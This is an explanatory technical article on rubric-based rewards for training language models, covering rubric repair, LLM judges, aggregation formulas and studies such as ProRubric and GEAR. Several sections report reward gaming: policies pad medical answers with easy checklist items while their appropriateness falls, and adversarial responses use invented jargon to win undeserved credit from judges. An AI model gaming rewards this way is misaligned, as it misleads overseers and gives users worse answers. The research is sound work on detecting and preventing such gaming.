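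Li and colleagues also wrote new rubrics for RaR's questions. The policy trained with the original rubrics scored 47.7 on HealthBench, and the one trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1. Much of this improvement may come from using newer models to write the rubrics. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the RaR rubrics, and rubrics obtained by directly prompting GPT-5.1 already led to a score of 60.9 on a different set of questions.

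### Attacking the rubric before training

The kettle rubric doesn't check the stated cause of the fault. To find such gaps in advance, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model attack each rubric and another repair it. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the response got full marks.

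In each round of the RubricArmor method, an attacker model writes a deliberately flawed response and names its defect. The attack succeeds only if the response meets every criterion in the rubric and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted if the flawed response no longer gets full marks and a reviewer model finds that the valid criteria are still intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds but ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

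Yang and colleagues measured how often the resulting rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, RubricArmor reached 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for direct prompting and 74.0% for the best competing method. Both parts of the attack contributed. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote a response without deliberate flaws. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

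Using a stronger model to write the rubrics can improve accuracy more than repairing them does. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, repairs raised the accuracy of rubrics from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite from 62.1% to 73.6%, while rubrics from DeepSeek-v4-Flash reached 83.5% without repairs. Rubrics from GLM-5.1 started at 85.4%, and repairs added less than a percentage point.

The better rubrics also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained three policies on 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by small margins. The method requires many model calls for each rubric, and a mistaken quality judge can add a criterion that penalises good responses. The attacker also has to predict what a policy will do before it is trained.

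### Adding criteria during training

Online Rubrics Elicitation avoids this guesswork by looking at the policy's rollouts. At each training step, it samples eight responses from the current policy and eight from a control, either the original model or the policy from the previous step, and pairs them up. For each pair, o3-mini looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria, which must refer to something in one of the two responses. After duplicates are removed, about eight new criteria are added to the original rubric. The judge then scores the rollouts against the longer list.

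One of the study's examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. Two responses mention it. One adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unnecessary remark about acidic conditions. The rubric gives both the same credit, though comparing them directly can distinguish them.

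*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* supports the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}\;\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update that the complete set of criteria would give, $g_R$ is the update from the current rubric, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total size of the missing criteria's weights. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to its parameters. If the kettle rubric lacks only "states the correct cause of the fault", with a weight of 3, then $\|w_I\|_1$ is 3, and adding that criterion reduces it to zero. The argument assumes that a complete set of true criteria exists and that the judge applies it correctly. Nothing ensures that the criteria o3-mini adds belong to that set, and a wrong one could make the update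 worse.

Adding criteria to fixed human-written rubrics raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 54.0% when the control was the original model, and to 55.0% when it was the previous policy. After correction for response length, the win rate rose less, from 28.0% to 31.5% and 30.4% respectively, so longer responses probably explain part of the gain. When o3-mini was given single responses instead of pairs, the uncorrected win rate was 48.1%. Many of the new criteria required evidence or practical detail, and some targeted gaming, such as one that discouraged listing too many things.

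The drawback is that the standard changes during training. A reward of 0.8 late in the run may reflect different criteria than the same reward at the start, and nobody reviews the new criteria before they take effect.

### Whose standards the rubric contains

All these methods pass on the standards of quality of their source, whether that is the annotators of a preference dataset or a model that writes rubrics, such as GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues call this perspective bias, and warn that a single model's criteria can rule out valid responses that present the matter differently. Merging rubrics from several models should reduce the problem, but the models may share blind spots, and a model still resolves the disagreements between them.

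Liu and colleagues derived the criteria for *OpenRubrics* from preferences, but that approach doesn't remove the issue either. One prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred response negates the delight, while the rejected one says that no message came, so the rubric requires the rewrite to keep the sentence's structure. For the science and medical prompts, however, the preferences came from existing reward models, which ranked responses from several language models. The rubrics for those prompts therefore describe what scalar reward models already ranked higher.

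The weights are value judgements too. A safety regulator might give the warning to stop using the kettle a weight of 5 and ignore marketing language, while the manufacturer might care a lot about tone. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a way to get weights from the people concerned without asking them for numbers. The procedure starts with every possible set of weights. If someone prefers a 110-word notice with a phone number to an otherwise equal one that meets the word limit but has no phone number, the procedure discards every set in which the phone number doesn't outweigh the word limit. The study tried this with up to eight comparisons from each of 80 evaluators. Sometimes no set of weights fits all of a person's choices, so a weighted sum can't represent that person's preferences. The study concludes that even weights that do fit need a separate check against the person's other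 choices.

A rubric's standards are at least written down, so a doctor who disagrees with the figure of 150 milliequivalents can find and change it. But RaR's medical set alone has about 155,000 criteria, and RubricHub has far more, so people can read only a sample. The policy still trains on the criteria that no one has read.

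## How a judge checks a response against each criterion

A judge applies the rubric to every rollout. In the simplest arrangement, the judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the prompt, the response and one criterion. *Autorubric*, the open-source grading software by Rao and Callison-Burch, works this way. For the kettle notice, the judge might receive the criterion "Gives the phone number" and return MET, with a sentence or two quoting the number as evidence. The software instructs the judge to ignore the response's overall quality.

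When a criterion describes a fault, MET means that the fault is present. For example, a rubric might penalise telling owners to repair the kettle themselves. A notice that warns owners against repairs mentions them but doesn't tell owners to do them, so the right verdict is UNMET.

*Autorubric* also allows a third verdict, CANNOT_ASSESS, for cases such as garbled text, and its users choose how to score it. Suppose a notice meets the other four kettle criteria, but the judge can't assess the phone number. Skipping that criterion leaves 8 points out of 8, a reward of 1.0. Counting it as unmet gives 0.8, and half credit gives 0.9. *Autorubric* skips such criteria by default. In training, this default could reward a policy for writing text that the judge can't check.

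### Yes/no and graded verdicts

A yes/no verdict suits the phone number criterion, but it works less well for "Tells owners to stop using the kettle" if the notice only suggests using it less. Graded verdicts allow partial credit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions about images, and their judge can give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

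A judge also has more ways to be wrong when a criterion has more levels. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference verdicts for six criteria. The judge matched the reference 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness, it matched 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the criteria cover different qualities and a guess is more likely to be right with two options. On the sixth criterion, response length, the judge recognised 70% of the responses labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long, so a policy trained on its length verdicts could pad answers with little risk of a penalty.

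Asking the judge to explain its verdict helps people find mistakes, but it makes the judge's output longer. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the evidence on whether reasoning improves verdicts as mixed, and they make reasoning optional.

### How RLCF scores a requirement

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), in which a judge scores a response from 0 to 100 on each yes/no question in a checklist. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the instruction, the response and one question, and returns a number without an explanation. Its prompt describes five points on the scale. For example, 75 means the response is very effective with room for minor improvements, and 0 means it fails or contains a critical error.

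The judge generates its answer partly at random, so it might score the same item 75 on one attempt and 100 on the next. RLCF therefore averages 25 scores per item. If 15 are 100 and ten are 75, the item scores 90. Averaging reduces random error and makes ties less likely, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Using five samples instead of 25 cut grading time by more than half, with similar results on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains became less consistent, especially for requirements about content and situation.

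Language models are poor at checking things like how often a letter appears, so RLCF also checks some items with code. A model writes a short Python function for an item only if it is certain that the function will check the item exactly. It would write one for "Does the generated text contain any Arabic?", because a function can look for Arabic characters, but not for a requirement that a course plan include two mid-term exams and a final, because a plan can express this in many ways. RLCF converts the function's result to 0 or 100 and averages it with the judge's score.

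This average can move a correct score toward a wrong one. If a kettle notice with a 100-word limit runs to 130 words, and the program gives it 0 for length but the judge gives it 80, the notice still gets 40. Averaging makes more sense when the program is too crude. One response to the study's Spanish translation prompt jumbled several languages, and the program gave it 100 while the judge gave it 0.

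The share of FollowBench responses that met every constraint fell from 75.3% to 73.8% without the programs and to 73.6% without the judge. But other results weaken the case for adding programs. Oddly, removing them, though they mostly check format, raised the score on format constraints from 64.0% to 68.7% and lowered it on content constraints from 66.4% to 55.2%. When training started from a model without instruction tuning, the overall score was higher without programs (55.3%) than with them (51.7%).

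### Are narrow questions easier?

A judge that gives an overall rating has to decide what matters, check the response for it, weigh the findings and choose a number. A judge given a single criterion only has to check whether the response meets it. A self-contained criterion also supplies facts the judge may lack. For example, a small judge can check whether a response recommends about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate even if its training didn't teach it a safe dose. In the translation example, RLCF's judge scored both the correct translation and the jumble 100 when it had no checklist.

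Errors in separate verdicts can also partly cancel out. If a judge gets each of ten equally weighted criteria wrong 10% of the time, independently, the random error in the combined score has a standard deviation of about 0.095, compared with 0.3 for a single yes/no verdict. But if the judge is lenient on all ten criteria, the errors all raise the score and don't cancel.

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics help judges of different sizes. They took 3,027 HealthBench prompts with clinician-approved answers and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each answer, for example by removing a safety warning. Judges rated every response from 1 to 10, with or without the rubric, and the researchers measured accuracy as how often the better answer got the higher rating. The rubric raised accuracy at every judge size, with the largest gains for small judges.

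However, the judges read the full rubric and gave one rating, so the test supports giving judges explicit criteria but doesn't show that asking about each criterion separately helps. The test also suits rubrics well, because a list of required facts makes it easier to notice when one has been removed from an answer.

The same researchers trained policies with four judges and measured the results on HealthBench:

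| Judge during training | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The smallest judge gained the most here too, but results didn't improve steadily with judge size. With rubrics, the policy trained using the smallest judge was better than those trained using the two larger Qwen judges.

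A general-purpose judge that answers narrow questions can still be less accurate than a trained preference model. The checklist study found that, on the original RewardBench, checklist scores picked the better response in 88.5% of reasoning pairs and 71.4% of safety pairs. The 27B Skywork model picked it in 98.1% and 93.0%.

### Judge errors and attempts to fix them

In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, Gemini-3-Flash ranked the conversations fairly well, but its combined scores were 0.17 too high on average. A judge's leniency cancels out, like the constant in a scalar model's scores, if it applies equally to every rollout for a prompt, but not if it applies only to some kinds of response.

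The researchers then tried several common remedies on three judges. They showed each judge example verdicts, shuffled the order of the answer options, and repeated the judging and combined the results. The table gives each judge's accuracy with examples and shuffling, and the change in percentage points when one setting is altered.

| Judge | Accuracy | Without examples | Without shuffling | With repeated judging |
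|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60.4% | −0.6 | −0.4 | at most +1.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.0% | −2.7 | −4.3 | −2.0 to −4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.4% | +2.1 | +4.6 | +2.1 to +5.4 |

No remedy helped all three judges, and the choice of judge mattered far more than any setting. A majority vote among the three was right 57.1% of the time, less often than Gemini alone. Each configuration ran only once, so the small differences may be noise.

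Training the judge for the task can help more. Yu and colleagues trained theirs on about 18,000 examples, using the median verdict of several frontier models as the correct answer. Accuracy per criterion rose from 71.7% to 95.0%. Responses had about three criteria each, and the share with every verdict correct rose from 51.9% to 87.3%. If errors were independent, a judge with 95% accuracy would get every verdict right on a ten-criterion rubric only about 60% of the time. A verdict that repeats a mistake made by most of the frontier models also counts as correct in these figures.

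Yu and colleagues also limit what the judge decides and sees. If a criterion has an exact answer, such as a time, the judge, a language model, only extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. The program's result is final, whereas RLCF would average it with a judge's score. The judge doesn't see the target, so it can't copy it. It doesn't see the image either, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the response for it.

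To test these precautions, the researchers built 1,000 defective responses. Some discussed the problem without giving a final answer, and others gave a plausible but wrong one. A third type, adversarial responses, used tricks such as invented jargon or elaborate algebra to hide that the answer was missing. The table shows how often the judge gave each type undeserved credit and how accurately it judged ordinary responses.

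| Setting | Accuracy, ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Judge sees the targets | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The four versions look equally good on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal the differences between them. Even with all the precautions, the judge gave adversarial responses undeserved credit 18% of the time, and training would reinforce those responses.

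The best policy trained with the full method averaged 78.2 on 15 visual benchmarks, up from 73.5 before training. Training on the same data while checking only the final answer gave 77.4. The full method also combines scores differently, so better judging may not explain the whole 0.8-point difference.

### The cost of checking every criterion

With $P$ prompts, $N$ rollouts per prompt and $K$ criteria, separate checking requires $P \times N \times K$ judgments per training step. A scalar reward model needs only $P \times N$ passes. For 64 prompts, 8 rollouts and 10 criteria:

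$$64 \times 8 \times 10 = 5{,}120 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 64 \times 8 = 512$$

The gap is usually wider in practice, because the judge also has to write out each verdict. Sampling 25 scores per judgment, as RLCF does, would turn 5,120 judgments into 128,000 scores. RLCF avoids doing this scoring at every step by scoring only two responses per instruction, once, before training.

Checking each criterion separately can still be affordable. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small policy with 32 prompts per step, 8 rollouts per prompt and an average of 7.4 criteria per rollout, which comes to about 1,900 verdicts per step. They put the judge's total cost at about $12 for 50 steps.

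Batching reduces the number of calls by giving the judge the whole list and asking for a verdict on each criterion. In the example above, this means 512 calls with ten verdicts each. The cost falls by much less than tenfold, since the judge still writes every verdict and providers often charge less for text that is repeated across calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), separate calls cost 1.8 times as much as batched ones for one judge and 1.6 times for another.

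The risk is that criteria affect each other's verdicts, a problem that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. An ideal judge $\mathcal{M}$ would satisfy

$$\mathcal{M}(c,R)[r] = \mathcal{M}(c,R')[r]$$

for every conversation $c$, every criterion $r$ and any two lists $R$ and $R'$ that contain it. If deleting the marketing criterion changes the verdict on the phone number, the judge fails this test. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that longer rubrics create more opportunities for interference.

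The effect of judging several criteria in one call seems to depend on the judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that this batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, marked criteria as met more often, and its verdicts shifted with a criterion's position in the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed less, and the effect on later use of the verdicts was limited. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, switching between separate and batched calls changed accuracy significantly in only two of 27 comparisons, by about six points each.

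Another concern is the halo effect, where a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 judges that scored essays. On one set of essays, the judges' median halo correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The halo effect is a reason to test a batched judge, but human raters are at least as prone to it.

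Checking fewer criteria also saves money. A program can count the words in a kettle notice, so the word-count criterion needs no judge. Developers can also drop criteria permanently, though this may weaken the reward. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the essential criteria, the HealthBench score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%. Dropping only the pitfall criteria made no difference to the score.

A third option is to check a different subset of the criteria at each step. Checking four criteria out of ten reduces the 5,120 judgments to 2,048. The judge must use the same four for all the rollouts for a prompt, because otherwise one kettle notice might score higher than another only because its criteria were easier to meet. The policy also gets no reward at that step for meeting the other six. A sensible compromise is to check the most important criteria every time and rotate the rest.

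## How the verdicts are combined into a reward

After the judge checks a kettle notice, a formula turns the verdicts into one number. The formula determines which failed criteria a notice can offset by meeting others. Suppose the policy writes four notices for the same prompt. Notice A meets every criterion except the most important one, which is to tell owners to stop using the kettle. Notice B meets only that criterion. Notice C tells owners to stop, gives the phone number and stays within 100 words, but it contains marketing language and doesn't name the model. Notice D only gives the phone number.

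### Four ways to combine the same verdicts

The most common formula is the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the verdict on criterion $i$, either 1 or 0, and $w_i$ is its weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. Notices A and B both earn 5 of the 10 points, C earns 8 and D earns 2.

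A rubric also needs a rule for scoring faults. Gunjal and colleagues word faults, such as misinformation, as things to avoid, and add credit when the response avoids them. They set the weights in their weighted sum by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Because avoiding a fault adds credit, a response can earn credit by leaving things out. An empty kettle notice contains no marketing language and stays within 100 words, so it earns 0.2, as much as notice D. HealthBench instead gives faults negative weights, so a fault subtracts points and its absence adds none.

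In whole-rubric scoring, or implicit aggregation, the judge does the combining:

$$R_{\text{whole}} = f(x, y, \{c_1, \dots, c_K\})$$

The function $f$ is the judge itself, which reads the prompt $x$, the response $y$ and all $K$ criteria, and returns a rating that developers rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge may or may not mark notice A down severely for the missing warning, and nobody can work out its rating from the verdicts. According to Gunjal and colleagues, a fixed weighted sum gives more control and is easier to interpret, but its weights are hard to tune and the result can be brittle.

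A third formula puts the criteria into groups and pays for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it:

$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} v_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in G_k} w_i$$

The product is 1 if every verdict in group $G_k$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The warning and the phone number could form one group with a weight of 7, and the other three criteria another with a weight of 3. Notice A would then earn only the second group's weight.

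Finally, a gate makes the whole reward depend on one condition. With the warning as the condition, the formula is

$$R_{\text{gate}} = v_1 \times R_{\text{sum}}$$

The table applies the three formulas that use separate verdicts. It numbers the criteria in the rubric's order, so criterion 1 is the warning and criterion 2 is the phone number.

| Notice | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Groups (1–2 and 3–5) | Gate on criterion 1 |
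|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

C comes first every time, but the order of A and B changes. The weighted sum ties them, the groups put A ahead, and the gate puts B ahead. The gate's order makes the most sense for a safety recall, because a tidy notice that leaves people using a dangerous kettle has failed. Grouping does worst here because it gives B no credit for the warning. If the warning had its own group, B would get 0.5 again. How well grouping works therefore depends on which criteria are grouped together.

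### How a weighted sum rewards padding

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what a policy learns in medicine when its reward is a weighted sum. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to meet. Recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. If there are enough easy criteria, the policy can meet those instead and make up for the reward it loses by missing the emergency.

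Grouping changes this incentive. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$, and assume for simplicity that the criteria are independent. The gain in average reward from raising $p_i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in G_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

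Suppose the policy gives the phone number in 90% of its notices but the warning in only 20%. Under the weighted sum, including the phone number in ten more notices per hundred raises the average reward by 0.02, and doing the same with the warning raises it by 0.05. Under the grouping, the phone number adds only 0.014, because most notices that include it still lack the warning and so fail the group. The warning, which the policy usually omits, adds 0.063.

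Before any training, the researchers tested what the reward would encourage by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. These last two changes are indistinguishable from noise, since even paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about a point. When the judge scored the same criteria in groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward (−0.3), but deleting the most important recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8.

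### The ProRubric experiments

The study's own method, ProRubric, has a language model divide each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. The model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups: recognising the emergency (59), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). The first group fails if the answer leaves out urgent medical evaluation.

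The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical prompts and evaluated each policy on two measures. Coverage is the policy's score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, the same kind of criteria that training rewards. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear rather than buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both measures, while Doubao-mini, a model from another family, supplied the training rewards.

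The table shows the results for the smaller model, averaged over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole-rubric scoring | 36.7 | 34.9 |
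| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but more than halved appropriateness. A developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the model had improved. The trained policy's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", this policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, while the ProRubric policy met both in 5,277 characters. The pattern was the same at 8 billion parameters, where appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 under the weighted sum and to 45.8 under ProRubric.

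The most informative comparison is between the weighted sum and the groups with the original wording, because both use the same criteria. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Whole-rubric scoring recovered 10.7, about as much as ProRubric, without any rewriting. Partial credit within groups did nearly as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the researchers don't claim that requiring every criterion is the best rule. None of the better-performing rewards scores each original criterion separately and adds up the results.

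In the grouped versions, the judge gives one verdict on each group of criteria. No program multiplies separate verdicts, although the formula suggests that one does. The experiment therefore changed how the criteria were judged as well as how the verdicts were combined. Judging a group as a whole may make the judge stricter or more attentive to how an answer fits together. The result supports judging criteria jointly, but the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from joint judging and how much from the formula.

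### Other explanations for the loss

The answers grew much longer, which may have lowered their appropriateness. However, halving the maximum response length made the weighted-sum policy's answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point. All the main runs already penalized responses longer than 4,096 tokens, which evidently didn't prevent the padding.

Poorly chosen weights might also be responsible. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, zeroed the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave criteria for needless tests a negative weight, but appropriateness was slightly lower than before. Similarly, if the warning in the kettle rubric had a larger weight, the phone number and word limit would still add their fixed amounts to the reward.

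Another standard remedy is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the starting model. At the strongest setting, a coefficient of 0.04, the weighted-sum policy kept an appropriateness of 49.3, but its coverage rose only to 28.4 because it had learned little. The two rewards differed most clearly at a coefficient of 0.01, where ProRubric reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. The researchers had set thresholds in advance for ProRubric's lead at coefficients of 0.005 and 0.04. The lead met the first threshold and narrowly missed the second.

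They also fine-tuned the model to imitate RubricHub's sample responses, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates. The resulting model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model, and about the same as ProRubric on coverage. The rubrics were evidently good enough to pick out sound medical answers, and the harm came from rewarding the policy for raising the score over hundreds of steps.

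A missing criterion explains part of the loss, which makes it harder to blame the formula alone. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The weighted sum's appropriateness then rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as high as grouping the original criteria had raised it. ProRubric rose to 43.1 and whole-rubric scoring to 44.1. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it closely resembles what the physician criteria test. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar reversal to rubrics that omit important faults, and the two explanations are compatible.

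The ProRubric policy still scores 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. During training, the weighted-sum policy lost about 20 points in the first 50 steps, while the ProRubric policy lost about five and then declined more gradually. ProRubric probably still falls short because it adds up its groups' scores. In the car-accident example, an answer that fails to recognise the emergency but satisfies the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or about 0.75.

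### Science, writing and the choice of judge

To compare results across four domains, the researchers scored policies on 200 prompts in each. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to check whether each response dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, left out unhelpful or repeated material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change in points from the untrained model.

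| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Changing how the judge combined the original criteria recovered most of the loss in dialogue and part of it in medicine. In science, grouping and whole-rubric scoring each recovered at most 3.2 points with the original wording, and rewriting the criteria one by one recovered no more. ProRubric's combination of grouping and rewriting recovered 7.5 points. The science criteria require results, such as the derivation of an energy threshold, so naming a concept seldom earns credit. In the editing test, 195 of 300 such edits left the science reward unchanged. The policy still gained reward by adding correct but unrequested material, which was enough to lower appropriateness.

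Writing improved under both rewards, so a weighted sum doesn't always do harm. The researchers leave the reason open. Additional material may be more useful in responses to writing prompts, but the domains also differ in the number and type of criteria, and four domains are too few to separate these causes.

All these measurements depend on model judges, which don't always agree. When two judges compared pairs of medical answers without seeing a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum policy in 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. DeepSeek mostly preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80% of decided pairs. In science, DeepSeek preferred the weighted-sum policy in 262 of 300 pairs, even though its criterion-by-criterion scores showed a loss of appropriateness. It apparently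 gave the extra completeness more weight when it compared whole answers.

Physicians' labels offer some check on the main results. On HealthBench's physician criteria, DeepSeek's agreement with individual physicians was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.65 between physicians. On criteria about complex responses, it was only 0.45, compared with 0.57 between physicians. The size of the loss also depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek judged the responses and by 8.2 when Doubao-lite, a model related to the training judge, did. The direction of the effect in medicine is therefore better established than its size.

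### Vetoes

ProRubric's failure clauses void one group at a time, but a veto is a gate that voids the entire reward when the judge finds a particular fault. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto to train a model that answers questions about images. A fault such as describing an object that isn't in the picture can make the rest of an answer worthless, even if most of its statements are true.

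Their reward has one part for the final answer, $R_{\text{ans}}$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The other part, $R_{\text{rub}}$, is a weighted sum over the positive criteria. Written with the veto as a factor $g$, the reward is

$$R = g\,\big[\,0.5\,R_{\text{ans}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rub}}\,\big]$$

The factor is 0 if the judge confirms that the response contains a pitfall listed in the rubric, and 1 otherwise. A response with the correct answer and a rubric score of 0.8 normally receives a reward of 0.9, but a confirmed pitfall reduces this to 0. In the weighted sum that Gunjal and colleagues used, the same pitfall would have lowered the reward slightly less than one missing essential fact.

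A veto makes judge errors more damaging. If a rubric has three pitfalls and the judge wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of faultless responses lose their entire reward. Tian and colleagues require a confirmed violation, so a judge call that fails or returns unreadable text doesn't trigger the veto, though a confidently wrong verdict still does.

Their experiments don't show how much the veto helps, because none of the comparisons removes only the veto. Adding the rubric to the answer reward raised the average over four image-understanding measures from 66.25 to 67.74, and a version that credited criteria separately reached 68.04. The argument for the veto is that some faults should not be offset by strengths elsewhere, which is most convincing for faults that a judge can recognise reliably.

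### Credit that depends on another criterion

A gate on the kettle warning removes all credit when the warning is missing, even for parts of the response that are still useful. A more selective method is to record which criteria depend on which others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that cites evidence for a wrong claim. A judge can correctly find that the response uses evidence, but giving credit for it makes little sense when the claim is wrong. Penalties can also depend on other criteria. For example, a response should lose credit for omitting a medical caveat only if it gives medical advice.

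Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of these dependencies for each rubric before training. A retention factor $\lambda$ says how much credit a criterion keeps when the one it depends on fails. The default is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. The adjusted score of criterion $i$ is

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

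Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for the criterion, between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria it depends on. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with $\hat q_i$ in place of the verdicts. The calculation starts with the criteria that depend on no others, then moves on to those that depend on them. It took about 4 milliseconds per response on HealthBench.

Suppose the kettle warning is a strong prerequisite for the phone number, because people who don't know the kettle is dangerous are unlikely to call. Notice A has no warning, so its phone number earns 0.4 points instead of 2, and the notice's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.34. Notice D's reward falls from 0.2 to 0.04, while B and C keep 0.5 and 0.8. The four rewards now all differ, and the order from highest to lowest is C, B, A, D. If the judge gave a warning an uncertain verdict of 0.5, the phone number would keep 60% of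 its credit. A strict gate would have to count the warning as either present or absent.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, changing only how they combined the criterion scores into a reward. The table gives the average score on tests of medical dialogue, writing and legal reasoning. The strict gate uses the same graph as GEAR but removes all credit when a prerequisite fails.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Strict gate | GEAR |
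|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
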